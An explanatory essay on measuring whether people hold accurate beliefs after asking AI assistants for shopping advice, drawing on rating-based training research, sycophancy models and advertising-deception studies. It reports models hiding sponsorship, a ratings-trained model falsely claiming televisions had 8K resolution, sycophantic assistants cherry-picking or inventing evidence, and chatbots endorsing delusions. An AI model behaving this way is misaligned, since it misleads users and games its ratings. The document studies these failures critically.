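# Measuring Whether People Hold Accurate Beliefs After Consulting an AI Assistant

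## What can change when someone asks an AI for advice

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, that answers questions in ordinary language. People ask assistants which phone to buy, which hotel to book and which insurance plan to take. Developers mostly judge the advice by whether users rate it highly, return to the assistant and prefer its answer to a competitor's.

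Another test measures belief accuracy, which is how closely a user's beliefs about an option match the known facts after the user has consulted the AI. Someone who has just asked about a phone, for example, may be right or wrong about its battery, price or camera. To measure belief accuracy, a researcher needs a ground truth, meaning facts that the researcher has fixed or verified in advance. The researcher then asks people what they believe and scores their answers against those facts.

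Belief accuracy is easy to confuse with related things, such as whether the assistant's answer was true or whether the user bought the right phone. A small example shows how they differ.

### A vacuum cleaner and a shopper

Suppose a researcher makes up a cordless vacuum cleaner, the Brindle, and writes its fact sheet:

- **Run time:** 40 minutes on low power, 12 minutes on full power
- **Filter:** washable
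- **Warranty:** two years, battery excluded
- **Weight:** 2.6 kg
- **Price:** $220, which is $40 less than its rival, the Calder

The Calder is also invented. It runs for 30 minutes on full power and has the same filter, warranty and weight as the Brindle. Invented products are useful here because nobody has owned one or read a review of it, so a participant's beliefs about the Brindle can come only from the conversation or from guesswork.

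The shopper has $300 to spend and lives in a carpeted flat that takes 20 minutes to clean. Carpet needs full power, and the shopper wants to finish on one charge. The Calder can do this and the Brindle can't, but the shopper doesn't know that yet. They ask an assistant whether the Brindle is a good buy.

Six things can now go well or badly.

| Outcome | What the researcher looks at | A good result for this shopper |
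|---|---|---|
| Truth of the statements | Each factual claim in the assistant's answer, checked against the sheet | Every claim matches the sheet |
| Belief accuracy | What the shopper believes about the machines, checked against the same sheet | The shopper believes the Brindle lasts 12 minutes on full power |
| Confidence | How sure the shopper is of each belief | Sure of the beliefs that are right, doubtful of the others |
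| Stated preference among products | Which machine the shopper says they like or would choose | The Calder |
| Choice | Which machine the shopper actually takes | The Calder |
| Satisfaction rating | The shopper's score for the assistant or the experience, usually given right after the conversation | High, if the conversation helped |

The truth of the statements is the easiest of the six to measure, because a researcher can check it without a shopper. Everything else in the table requires a person. Measuring confidence also requires many beliefs, because one answer can't show whether a person's confidence is justified. Researchers look for calibration, the match between how confident people are and how often they are right. If a shopper is well calibrated, about 80% of the things they are 80% sure of are true. The researcher can grade the shopper's choice from the sheet without asking the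 shopper's opinion. This grade is the true utility of the choice, a score for how well the chosen option meets the shopper's requirements.

### How the outcomes come apart

An answer with no errors can still leave someone with a false belief. For example, a shopper reads that the Brindle runs for up to 40 minutes, has a washable filter and costs $40 less than the Calder, all of which is on the sheet. The shopper concludes that the Brindle will clean the flat with time to spare, says they prefer it, buys it and gives the assistant five stars. On the first Saturday, it stops after 12 minutes. A fact-checker would find nothing wrong with the answer, but the shopper was wrong about the fact that decided the purchase. A careless researcher could also miss the problem by asking only about run time on low power, which the shopper would get right.

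Omissions of this kind are easy to find in tests of language models, the systems underneath assistants. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) had models play a travel-booking assistant for a site with sponsoring airlines, while a simulated customer asked to book with a non-sponsoring airline. When ten openly available models brought up the sponsored alternative, they failed to disclose the sponsorship clearly about 72% of the time. No human customers took part, so the study did not measure what a reader would have believed.

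A false statement can also leave someone with an accurate belief. Suppose the answer states, falsely, that the Brindle's warranty covers the battery for five years. The shopper, who has owned cordless drills, doubts this, looks up the warranty and ends up with the right belief. Hanford-Ostmann and Liebergen (2026) reported in *AI shopping assistants growing in popularity, but consumer trust still lags* that most shoppers verify an assistant's recommendation before buying, especially for costly or health-related purchases. Because the Brindle is an invented product, it has no manufacturer's page to look up unless the researcher builds one. An experiment without such a page may overstate how much harm a false statement does outside the laboratory.

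A person can have the wrong level of confidence even when their belief is accurate. One shopper learns that the Brindle lasts 12 minutes on full power and believes it, but would put the odds at barely better than even. That belief is accurate, but the shopper may not act on it. Another shopper is wrongly certain that the machine lasts 40 minutes on carpet. This shopper is worse off than someone who holds the same belief less confidently, because a person who is certain has no reason to check.

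What people say they would choose can also differ from what they choose. The shopper may fully understand the run times, say they would choose the Calder, and then buy the Brindle to save $40. Their beliefs are accurate, but anyone counting only purchases would blame the advice. Or the shopper may buy the Calder because they think it is lighter, when the two machines weigh the same. The purchase then looks right even though it rests on a false belief. The shopper can't count on the same luck in their next decision, which is a good reason to measure beliefs even where choices are easy to record.

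Satisfaction can diverge from all of these. A shopper who hoped to hear that the cheap machine would be good enough may give a lukewarm score to an answer that correctly recommends a more expensive one. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) found a similar gap when frequent readers picked an e-book using either a search page or a chatbot. The chatbot's users were more satisfied, but no more confident that the book suited them, and when the chatbot promoted sponsored titles without labelling them, fewer than one in four users noticed any bias. A low opinion of the assistant does not necessarily protect people either. Zac and Gal gave 265 people 15 euros each to spend on clothing. Those who used a chatbot trusted their tool less and found the task harder than those who used ordinary search, but they spent more, on clothes that other buyers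 had rated no better.

### Preferences and beliefs about what?

"Stated preference" has two meanings in this field. A shopper can state a preference for a product ("I'd take the Calder") or for an assistant ("I liked the answer from A better than the one from B"). Developers collect a great deal of the second kind by showing people two answers and asking which is better. A preference for an assistant doesn't always go with a preference for the better product. If assistant A makes the Brindle, the worse vacuum cleaner, sound like a bargain, the shopper may prefer both assistant A and the Brindle as a result. A report of "user preference" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether people preferred a product or an assistant.

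A person who asks an AI for advice can form beliefs about both the subject and the assistant's reliability. A shopper might believe that "the Brindle runs for 40 minutes on full power" and that "this assistant is usually right about vacuum cleaners." The first belief can be checked against the product's fact sheet and the second against the assistant's error rate. The shopper can be right about one and wrong about the other. For example, a shopper who knows that the assistant is right nine times in ten may still believe the one answer that is wrong.

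Surveys about trust measure only beliefs about the assistant. *Tech companies want AI to shop for you* (Sataua, 2026) describes a Bank of America survey on holiday shopping in which 26% of the Americans who did not plan to use AI said they don't trust its recommendations. *More Consumers Considering Using AI For Holiday Shopping* (KPRC AM 950, 2026) covers a YouGov poll in which 56% worried about outdated information. Neither result shows whether people who use an assistant end up right or wrong about what they are buying.

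A user's belief about whether the assistant is steering them toward particular products can also change. Researchers call a user's success at noticing this steering "promotion detection". They can check the user's belief against a ground truth whenever the experimenter decided which products to promote.

### Which questions have a ground truth

A researcher can score a belief only if there is a correct answer to compare it with. The Brindle's run time has one if the question names the power setting. Without the setting, "How long does it run?" has two correct answers on the sheet, so a study that asks it that way will mark some well-informed people wrong. Weight and warranty are straightforward. Price has a correct answer for a given seller on a given day, which is easy to establish for an invented product and harder for a real one.

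Whether a product meets a requirement is also a matter of fact, once someone has stated the requirement. The flat takes 20 minutes on full power and the Brindle lasts 12, so the Brindle fails. This is often the most useful belief to ask about, because the shopper has to combine a fact about the machine with a fact about their own life. The "up to 40 minutes" answer went wrong at this step.

Taste and style have no ground truth. A fact sheet can't establish whether the Brindle looks good in a hallway, or whether an extra 18 minutes of full power is worth $40 to a particular shopper. "Which is the best vacuum cleaner?" has no right answer until the shopper decides what "best" means. Most of what a reader wants from a novel is also a matter of taste. Salvi and colleagues could score readers' guesses about which books the chatbot was promoting, because they had picked the sponsored titles at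 random themselves, but they could not have marked a reader wrong for liking a book.

Quality falls in between. Zac and Gal used Amazon users' ratings as a stand-in for it, which is reasonable for their purpose, though those ratings are averages of people's opinions. How long a product will last is a factual question, but nobody knows the answer on the day of purchase. One chatbot in their experiment urged a shopper to buy a more expensive T-shirt because "it might save you in the long run". That claim could change someone's beliefs a good deal, but a researcher would struggle to mark it true or false.

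### Why it matters now

People now commonly use AI assistants to look things up. In Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026), 42% of US adults reported using chatbots to search for information and 20% to get medical advice. Pew surveyed 5,119 adults that February but did not list shopping among the uses, and the commercial surveys that do cover shopping give very different results. The research firm Numerator polled more than 5,000 US consumers and found that one in five had used AI for shopping help, according to Retail Customer Experience's *More consumers using AI tools but still lots of mistrust* (2026). In a survey from the trade publication Search Engine Land, the share was 77.6%. Differences in wording and in who answered could account for much of that gap, so neither number is a safe estimate.

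Trends in people's plans and behavior also differ. In the Bank of America survey, 72% of Americans said they did not plan to use AI for holiday shopping in 2026, up from 49% a year earlier. But Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) reports that visits to US retail sites from AI tools rose 91% from the previous Cyber Monday. Those visits ended in a purchase 72% more often than other visits did, compared with 17% more often the year before. Adobe, which sells analytics to retailers, counts only people who click a link, so its data miss shoppers who read the advice and then drive to a store. The growth rate also doesn't show what share of all visits came from AI tools. The purchase figures measure choices rather than beliefs, so a buyer who is wrong about a product's battery life counts the same as one who is right.

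AI companies have begun showing ads at the same time. Google put ads in AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results, on desktop computers in May 2025 and extended them to eleven more countries by that December, according to Maier and colleagues. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in early 2026 and shows them only to users of its Free and Go plans, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* (2026). OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reports that by October 21 the ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. It also says that more than 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week. An OpenAI executive said in August that 20% of weekly users show "commercial intent", according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI says ChatGPT ad revenues have grown 25% in weeks*. ChatGPT had over a billion weekly users at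 the time, so that would be more than 200 million people.

OpenAI says in *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) that ads are clearly labeled, kept separate from answers and do not influence them. If so, advertisers can't alter what the assistant says. But an ad on the same screen as an answer could still affect what people believe, and the company also plans to explore "more native ways" for businesses to interact with consumers in ChatGPT. OpenAI judges the rollout by tracking measures of "trust, relevance, and overall experience". A shopper whose Brindle has stopped working could have scored well on all of these the evening before. Developers also use people's ratings of answers in training, so anything that raises ratings without making beliefs more accurate can shape the next model too.

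## Why a satisfied user can be misinformed

A satisfaction rating given at the end of a conversation is partly a prediction. When the shopper gave the assistant five stars for its advice on the Brindle, they hadn't cleaned anything with it yet, so the rating reflected how well they expected the Brindle to clean. That expectation came from the assistant's answer, so the answer influenced the rating it received.

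### Foresight value and hindsight value

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, turned this observation into a pair of definitions. They begin with utility, the total benefit a user gets from whatever happens after the conversation, with later benefits counting for less than earlier ones. Nobody knows at the time of rating how things will turn out, so anyone who wants to put a number on the advice has to average over the possibilities:

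Foresight value = sum over all s of b(s) × EU(s)

Hindsight value = sum over all s of w(s) × EU(s)

Here s is a way the world might be, such as "the machine lasts 12 minutes on full power". EU(s) is the user's expected utility if s is true, given what they will do next. b(s) is the probability the user assigns to s after the conversation, and w(s) is the probability from a source that the conversation can't influence. Liang and colleagues use a language model that simulates what happens after a purchase without seeing what the assistant told the user. A researcher studying an invented product can use its fact sheet instead.

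The user's goals and actions are the same in both formulas. Only the probabilities differ, so any gap between the two values comes from the user's beliefs.

Suppose a product is worth +1 to a shopper if it meets their requirement and −1 if it doesn't. After talking to an assistant, the shopper is 90% sure that the product meets the requirement. The foresight value of buying it, which is the value the shopper expects beforehand, is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8. But only 20% of products that fit the description meet the requirement, so the true expected value is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6. The shopper is happy to buy something that is, on average, worse than buying nothing.

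Satisfied customers can also be misinformed in markets without AI. A textbook chapter, *Asymmetric Information*, describes people buying an insect repellent too weak to work. They think they are getting more than their money's worth, but they are wasting it. The sellers don't get richer either, because competition eliminates their profits.

### Why training on ratings inflates expectations

Developers train assistants partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers raters prefer, and the developer adjusts the assistant to produce answers that the second model scores highly. If raters judge by foresight value, meaning how well they expect an answer to serve them before they see the outcome, an assistant that recommends products can earn a higher score either by finding a better product or by making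 the same product sound better.

In the example, an honest assistant would tell the shopper that the odds are 20%, and the shopper would buy nothing, for a value of 0. A rater choosing between the honest and inflated answers compares 0 with 0.8. A standard model of such choices, which Liang and colleagues also use, gives the probability of preferring an answer as 1 / (1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the answer's advantage in value and β is how reliably the rater follows that advantage. With β set to 1, the rater picks the inflated answer 69% of the time. If the rater first found out whether the product met the requirement, the figure would drop to 36%. Learning the outcome first would therefore change the rater's feedback from encouraging exaggeration to discouraging it, even though the rater's goals stay the same.

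This is a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it. The products on offer limit how far an assistant can raise its score honestly, but they don't limit how much it can exaggerate. In one of Liang and colleagues' simulated shops, a customer needed a television with 8K resolution, which none of the three in stock had. A model trained on immediate ratings claimed that two of them did.

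In another experiment, they trained a small open model, Llama-2-7b, on immediate ratings from simulated customers. Most of the ratings it then received were the maximum of five, but the average true utility was −0.71 on a scale from −1 to 1. Training on ratings given after the customers saw a simulated outcome produced an average true utility of 0.18. It was still 0.12 when Llama-2-7b itself simulated the outcomes, less accurately than the larger model used before. An imperfect simulator is good enough because its mistakes don't depend on the assistant's answer, so exaggerating no longer raises the ratings. A test with human shoppers supported the same conclusion.

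Waiting longer before asking for a rating also helps. Liang and colleagues prove that if raters compare two assistants by the first N steps after the conversation, the error in the comparison is at most γ^(N+1) × R / (1 − γ). R is the gap between the best and worst possible reward in one step, and γ is the discount, a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.9 and R at 2, the maximum error is 18 for a rating given immediately, 2.2 after 20 steps and 0.09 after 50. The proof assumes that the rater can see how well things are going at each step, which isn't possible with some purchases.

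### How agreement creates confidence

An assistant can also mislead someone without praising any product. Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) treats it as a problem of biased sampling. The paper models the user as an ideal Bayesian, someone who revises each belief exactly as much as the evidence justifies. The user tells the assistant a hypothesis, and the assistant replies with examples that fit it. The user's only mistake is assuming these examples are a fair sample of the world.

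Given a fair sample, this user would do well. Each example would favor whichever hypothesis predicts the evidence best, and after enough of them the user would be nearly certain of the truth, provided it was among the hypotheses they were considering. The sycophantic assistant instead draws its examples from the user's hypothesis, written h*. Let p(h) be the user's belief in a hypothesis h before the reply and p(d|h) the probability of seeing example d if h is true. The user's average belief in h after the reply is:

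sum over d of [ p(d|h) p(h) / p(d) ] × [ sum over h* of p(d|h*) p(h*) ]

The first bracket is Bayes' rule, in which p(d) is how likely the user thought example d was. The second bracket is how likely the assistant is to give that example. Because the assistant is drawing on the user's own beliefs, the second bracket equals p(d). The two cancel and leave p(h), so on average the user has learned nothing.

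An assistant that fits its evidence to what each user says can make individuals more confident without changing the group's average belief. Suppose a group of shoppers are 50% sure that a vacuum cleaner is good on carpet. If it is good, 80% of owners' reports are favorable, and if it isn't, 20% are. Half of the shoppers tell the assistant they think it's good, half say the opposite, and each receives one report made to fit what they said. A favorable report takes a shopper to 80% and an unfavorable one to 20%, so the average is still 50%, but nobody is undecided any more. A shopper who keeps repeating the same hypothesis and gets three favorable reports in a row will be more than 98% sure. These results are the same whether or not the vacuum cleaner is good on carpet.

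A study that reported only average beliefs would therefore miss the damage. The Brier score, which is the average squared gap between a stated probability and the truth (0 or 1), would show it. If the machine is bad on carpet, the group's score worsens from 0.25 to 0.34. In Batista and Griffiths's own rule-guessing experiment, people who used an ordinary chatbot also grew more confident without getting closer to the answer.

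### Sticking to facts and warning the user

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) used a simulation to test whether it is enough to stop assistants from making things up, or to warn users that assistants flatter them. The simulated user starts out 50% sure of a true claim, such as "vaccines are safe". In each round, the user voices an opinion for or against the claim, choosing each side with a probability equal to their current confidence in it. The assistant then looks at two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing toward the truth, and replies. An impartial reply reports one of the two at random, while a sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just voiced, even if the assistant has to invent it.

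The researchers varied the share of sycophantic replies from 0 to 100% and ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each setting. They counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the falsehood. A user who takes every reply at face value needs 12 more misleading reports than accurate ones to become that sure. The table shows which shares of sycophantic replies made this level of false confidence significantly more common than with an impartial assistant.

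| Simulated user | Assistant that can invent evidence | Assistant limited to true facts |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of sycophancy | 10% and above; half of all users are deluded at 100% | 10% and above, but less often |
| Aware of sycophancy | 10% to 50% | 20% and above |

True facts can still mislead. An impartial reply supports the false opinion 40% of the time. A sycophantic assistant can choose between two facts, so a user who voices the false opinion hears support for it if at least one fact favors it, which happens 1 − 0.6 × 0.6 = 64% of the time. Limiting the assistant to true facts still helps, because a user who voices the true opinion hears support 84% of the time.

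The user who knows about sycophancy tries to work out both the truth and how sycophantic the assistant is. If the assistant agrees with everything, the user soon notices and stops listening. A moderately sycophantic assistant is more dangerous because some of its replies are informative, so the user is right to give them some weight. Facts chosen to please are also harder to detect than inventions. With this user, an assistant restricted to facts caused more delusion than one that could invent evidence. Chandra and colleagues compare the result to "Bayesian persuasion" in economics, where a prosecutor can raise a judge's conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

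Chandra and colleagues argue that if an ideal reasoner is vulnerable, we shouldn't be surprised when ordinary people are. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that people are *more* vulnerable. Someone who ignores the assistant altogether reasons poorly but can't be misled by it. The simulated user also has no other source of information, whereas a shopper can read the manufacturer's page. Warnings also reduced the rate of harm at every level of sycophancy, in some cases to only slightly above the rate with an impartial assistant.

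Some evidence suggests that the loop exists outside simulations. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) examined chat logs from users with delusions, many of whom believed that the chatbot was sentient. The chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages and the users in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fit the logs much better than one in which only the users influenced the chatbots. Because the logs were chosen for their delusions, they can't be used to estimate how common the problem is. *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (2026) models the same loop mathematically. In its model, a user's opinion can settle in either of two stable positions, one of them delusional.

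Shopping has much lower stakes, but also a much lower threshold. In the example with payoffs of +1 and −1, the shopper buys once they are more than 50% sure, so one agreeable reply is enough to make an undecided shopper buy.

### The case for asking people what they prefer

There is still a serious case for treating users' preferences as the standard, partly because only users know their own goals. Liang and colleagues could compute true utility because they had assigned each customer a requirement. Their formula gives 0 for buying nothing and −1 for buying something that fails the requirement. A purchase that meets it scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid. A customer who pays $400 for a television when the cheapest suitable one costs $200 scores 0.5, even if they love the design of the one they bought and would gladly pay the difference again. Outside an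 experiment, a researcher who scores choices this way is guessing at what people want. In creative work there may be nothing to score, and Batista and Griffiths accept that going along with the user's ideas is often appropriate there.

Many false beliefs also make no difference to what people do. A shopper who is 90% sure that a product will suit them, when the true chance is 60%, is badly calibrated, but if buying is the right decision at either figure, the mistake does no harm beyond perhaps some disappointment. Liang and colleagues concede that inflated expectations "may be innocuous" in some cases. If a test of belief accuracy has ten questions about a kettle and the buyer has reason to care about only one, an assistant that covers only that one will lose marks for leaving out the other nine.

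Accuracy also takes time. *Agentic Markets* (Lucier, Immorlica and colleagues, 2026) models shoppers for whom inspecting each product takes effort. They stop when another inspection isn't worth it, so they knowingly buy with incomplete information. If a ten-minute check has a 5% chance of saving someone $40, it is worth $2 on average, and most people would rather skip it. An assistant that insisted on thoroughly informing everyone would waste a lot of its users' time and deserve low ratings.

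These are good reasons not to aim for belief accuracy about everything, but they are a weaker defense of satisfaction ratings. A shopper decides whether they need 20 minutes of full power, but not whether the Brindle provides it. Researchers can exclude irrelevant beliefs by asking only about facts that could change the decision. The more specific wording also takes little extra time to read, since "12 minutes on full power" is only one word longer than "up to 40 minutes". The strongest version of the case for satisfaction ratings is that people should judge the advice for themselves after seeing how it turned out, which works only if they do get to see the outcome.

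### When ratings and facts should agree

Economists have long sorted goods by when buyers can judge them. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated "search qualities", which a buyer can check before paying, from "experience qualities", which they can't. Nelson, in *Advertising as Information*, gives the style of a dress as an example of the former and the taste of canned tuna as an example of the latter. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, which buyers may be unable to judge even after using them. One product can have qualities of all three kinds:

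| Kind of quality | Example in a vacuum cleaner | When the buyer can tell | Rating that could reflect an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Weight | Before buying, by checking | Satisfaction rating, if the user checks first |
| Experience | Whether it cleans the flat on one charge | After using it | Hindsight rating |
| Credence | How much fine dust escapes the filter | Perhaps never | Neither |

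Sellers are fairly honest about search qualities because buyers can easily check them. Nelson points out that sellers can still exaggerate by up to the cost of the buyer's trip to the store, since a buyer who has already made the trip may as well settle for what is there. For an online shopper, the equivalent of the trip is the trouble of returning the item.

With experience qualities, sellers have to worry about whether customers will return. Nelson's profit formula counts first-time sales plus repeat sales. Suppose honest advertising brings a tuna seller 100 buyers, of whom 80% buy again, for 180 sales. Exaggeration brings in 150 buyers, but only 10% buy again, for 165 sales, so honesty is more profitable. People replace a vacuum cleaner only once a decade, so repeat sales hardly count and exaggeration sells more, 150 to 100.

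Repeat use can reveal more about an assistant than about a vacuum cleaner seller, because people consult an assistant about many things. A user whose Brindle stops after 12 minutes might not ask the same assistant about headphones. Whether people keep coming back could be a better sign of accurate advice than a rating given on the spot. But this requires the user to blame the assistant rather than the manufacturer, and to know next time that they are dealing with the same adviser. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) includes a market in which buyers can't recognize individual experts from one round to the next, so they can't avoid one who has cheated them. Users face a milder version of this problem when a developer regularly replaces an assistant's underlying model.

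Even ratings given in hindsight are unreliable for credence goods, which buyers can't fully judge after using them. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, give the example of a car that needs a small adjustment and gets a whole new engine. The owner can see that the car runs again, but not that most of the bill was unnecessary, and so has good reason to be satisfied. The same article cites a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may differ from other people in other ways, but the gap is what one would expect if informed patients turn down operations they don't need. Buyers can't detect some other qualities in the product at all, such as whether an egg came from a free-range hen. *Contesting fake news* (2025) calls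 such products "label credence goods". People who ask an assistant about supplements, repairs or medical treatment are often asking about credence goods, so their ratings deserve the least trust on these subjects.

AI could make some qualities easier to check. In Lucier and colleagues' example, someone hiring a caterer can check the cuisine and the available dates in advance but has to wait for the event to judge reliability. An AI agent could ask the caterer many more questions beforehand. The customer would then know more before paying, but only if the agent reports the answers accurately.

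Even for an ordinary vacuum cleaner, advice is partly a credence good, because buyers learn how well their choice works but not how well the rejected options would have worked. If an assistant wrongly talks a shopper out of buying the Calder, the shopper will never learn that it would have cleaned the flat on one charge. In Lucier and colleagues' model, a similar effect occurs across a whole market. When early buyers give a good business a poor reputation, later buyers stop trying it, and no new evidence arrives to correct the mistake.

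## How beliefs are elicited and scored

Someone who never discovers an error in an assistant's advice can't account for it when rating the advice, so researchers have to ask about the facts directly. Advertising researchers developed ways to do this in the 1970s and 1980s, when US regulators needed to know whether ads had misled people. Most of the choices in testing an AI assistant today first came up in disputes over ads for products such as bananas, cigarettes and frozen dinners.

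### Lessons from misleading ads

Gardner (1975), in *Deception in advertising*, defined deception by what consumers believe rather than by the ad's wording. Under his definition, quoted by Turk and Cooke in *What Is False, Deceptive or Misleading Advertising?*, an ad deceives if it leaves people with an untrue or potentially misleading belief that they wouldn't normally hold if they had reasonable knowledge. In one of Gardner's examples, detergent makers discover that many shoppers take colored crystals as a sign of cleaning power. A company that then advertises its blue crystals has deceived those shoppers, even if every word of the ad is true.

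Judging deception by people's beliefs requires deciding how many people must be wrong. The US advertising industry's review board never settled on a number. By Turk and Cooke's account, it ruled against a commercial for Alpo dog food after tests in which 58% of consumers thought the food was all beef. It cleared an ad for Bold that research suggested might mislead 33% of viewers, but ruled against Fram over a figure of 15%.

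Russo, Metcalf and Stephens (1981), in *Identifying Misleading Advertising*, argued that no cutoff could work, because a percentage doesn't show whether the ad caused the belief. They picked ten magazine ads with a misleading element and made a corrected version of each, changing only that element. For example, they changed the calorie count in an ad for Dole bananas from 85 to the true figure, 101. Each of the 82 participants saw some original ads and some corrected ones, and answered questions about other products without seeing an ad. The table shows the share of people who were wrong in the seller's favor for four of the products.

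| Product | Subject of the belief | Original ad | No ad | Corrected ad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chevrolet Nova | Price of the car in the picture | 65% | 0% | 16% |
| Dole bananas | Calories in a banana | 92% | 44% | 20% |
| Carlton cigarettes | Tar in the brand that comes second lowest | 92% | 94% | 40% |
| Nature Valley granola bars | Nutrients in a bar | 82% | 87% | 56% |

Of the ten ads, only those for the Nova and the bananas left people significantly more misinformed than seeing no ad. But six of the ten, including all four in the table, left people more misinformed than their corrected versions did. People who hadn't seen the granola ad already thought that a bar supplied 28% of the recommended daily amount of eight nutrients, on average, when the truth was 2%. The manufacturer could take advantage of that existing belief by calling the bars "wholesome". Russo and colleagues therefore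 counted an ad as misleading if it created, strengthened or took advantage of a false belief about how a product will perform.

The corrected ads were also just as persuasive about the products' real strengths. On average, 73% of people believed an accurate selling point after seeing either version, compared with 44% of those who saw no ad. But the groups were small, with 15 to 46 people in each. The granola finding is based on 14 out of 17 people compared with 9 out of 16. An ad for Kellogg's cereal passed the comparison with no ad even though 88% of the people who saw it were wrong, compared with 60% of those who didn't. A larger study might well have identified that ad as misleading.

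Surveys of this kind are now common evidence in US false-advertising cases, according to *Reference Guide on Survey Research* (Diamond, Kugler and Druckman, 2025). *Advertising Research Issues From FTC Versus Stouffer Foods Corporation* (Andrews and Maronick, 1995) describes a case that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought over Lean Cuisine frozen dinners. Stouffer's ads promised "less than 1 gram of sodium", which would be true of a dish with 990 milligrams. The FTC argued that people would take this to mean the dinners were low in sodium, while Stouffer argued that it had claimed only a reduction. When the FTC's researchers asked people what the ads conveyed, between 43% and 60% said that sodium was low, and only 5% to 14% said that it was lower or reduced. The FTC won. Survey methods took up about 40% of the Commission's opinion and nearly two thirds of the judge's initial decision.

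### Choosing a question format

The simplest way to measure a belief is with a true/false item. For the Brindle, the invented vacuum cleaner whose two-year warranty excludes the battery, the item might be "The warranty covers the battery." People can answer it in seconds, but someone who knows nothing has an even chance of being right. If everyone who doesn't know the answer guesses at random, the share who do know is twice the share of correct answers, minus one. For example, if 80% answer correctly, 60% know the answer and 20% guessed correctly. But people's guesses often lean the same way, as they did with the granola bars, and then this correction fails. Some people also tend to agree with whatever statement they read, so a good test mixes true statements with false ones.

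Numerical questions, such as "How many minutes does it run on full power?", are harder to get right by luck. They can also reveal where a belief came from. Half of the people who saw Dole's original ad answered exactly 85 calories, compared with one in 36 of those who saw no ad. The researcher has to decide how close an answer must be to count as correct. Russo and colleagues accepted 100 calories as well as 101, because people round. They also ignored errors that hurt the seller, reasoning that Dole would correct anyone who thought its bananas were more fattening than they are. That reasoning doesn't carry over to AI assistants, because an assistant can put a shopper off a good product and the manufacturer may never hear of it.

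Counting wrong answers treats a small error the same as a large one. In the Carlton test, the true figure for the rival brand was 1 milligram of tar, and answers of 2 and 10 milligrams counted as equally wrong. Recording the size of each error preserves more information, but a researcher can't add up errors in minutes, dollars and kilograms. Averaging answers can also hide errors. If half the shoppers think the Brindle runs for 4 minutes on full power and half think it runs for 20, the average matches the true figure of 12, even though every shopper is off by 8 minutes.

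A researcher who asks for probabilities ("How likely is it that the warranty covers the battery?") can tell a firm false belief from a vague one. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, had people look at photographs of faces and move a slider to show how likely each person was to be over 21. The slider had no starting value that could bias their answers. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, did not let people leave the slider at 50%, because they wanted them to take a side. That makes sense for studying changes of mind, but in a test of belief accuracy it would prevent someone who has no idea from answering honestly.

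Open recall questions hint least at the answer. A shopper asked "What do you remember about the warranty?" has to supply the content. However, people don't mention everything they believe, and someone has to read and classify their answers. Researchers in FTC cases usually start with open questions and then move to specific ones. The judge in the Stouffer case gave the company's own survey less weight partly because it did not do this.

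All of these except open recall benefit from a "don't know" option. Andrews and Maronick report that the FTC looks favorably on surveys that have one. The checklist in an earlier edition of the Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, a guide for US judges, includes the question of whether a survey used filter questions to reduce guessing. The option can change which assistant looks better. Suppose two assistants each leave 60% of shoppers with the right belief about the battery. With the first assistant, the remaining 40% are wrong, while with the second, 5% are wrong and 35% don't know. The second group is better off, since people who know they are unsure can check before they buy.

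A "don't know" option doesn't help with people who wrongly think they know. Diamond and colleagues imagine a survey taken just before the attacks of September 11, 2001, asking Americans whether they would volunteer for military service if someone bombed Washington. People might have answered sincerely and confidently and still been wrong about themselves.

### Asking before the conversation as well as after it

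Kovach and colleagues asked 377 people for their beliefs twice in each of 160 rounds, before and after an AI recommended "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", which shows how much each person's belief changed. Wu and colleagues also asked 304 people twice. They distinguish a belief switch, in which someone changes sides, from a belief shift, which is how far someone moves toward or away from the AI's position. A shopper who goes from 60% to 90% sure that a warranty covers the battery has shifted by 30 percentage points without switching.

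A switch or shift toward an assistant's position makes a belief more accurate only if the assistant is right. The Brindle's warranty doesn't cover the battery, so the shopper has moved further from the truth. How far people move also depends on what they believed beforehand. In the face experiment, people hardly moved when the AI confirmed something they already strongly believed, and moved more when it contradicted them. An assistant that talks to skeptics will therefore look more influential than one that talks to people who already agree with it, even if both give the same advice.

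After each answer, Wu and colleagues also asked people which side they thought the AI had taken. Participants moved away from the AI's position surprisingly often, and in many of these cases they had misread it. Without that question, the researchers might have interpreted these misreadings as distrust of the AI.

Asking people about their beliefs beforehand shows them what to look for. In a study of ads, they may then read more closely, and in a study of chatbots, they can also ask the assistant. A shopper who has just answered a question about the battery warranty is likely to bring it up in the conversation, and researchers will then overestimate how well the assistant informs people who hadn't thought to ask. If the product is invented, the earlier answer is only a guess anyway. It is usually better to ask only afterwards and compare the answers with those of a randomly assigned group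 who didn't use the assistant. A researcher who needs answers from both before and after can question half of the participants beforehand and check whether they end up with different beliefs from the rest.

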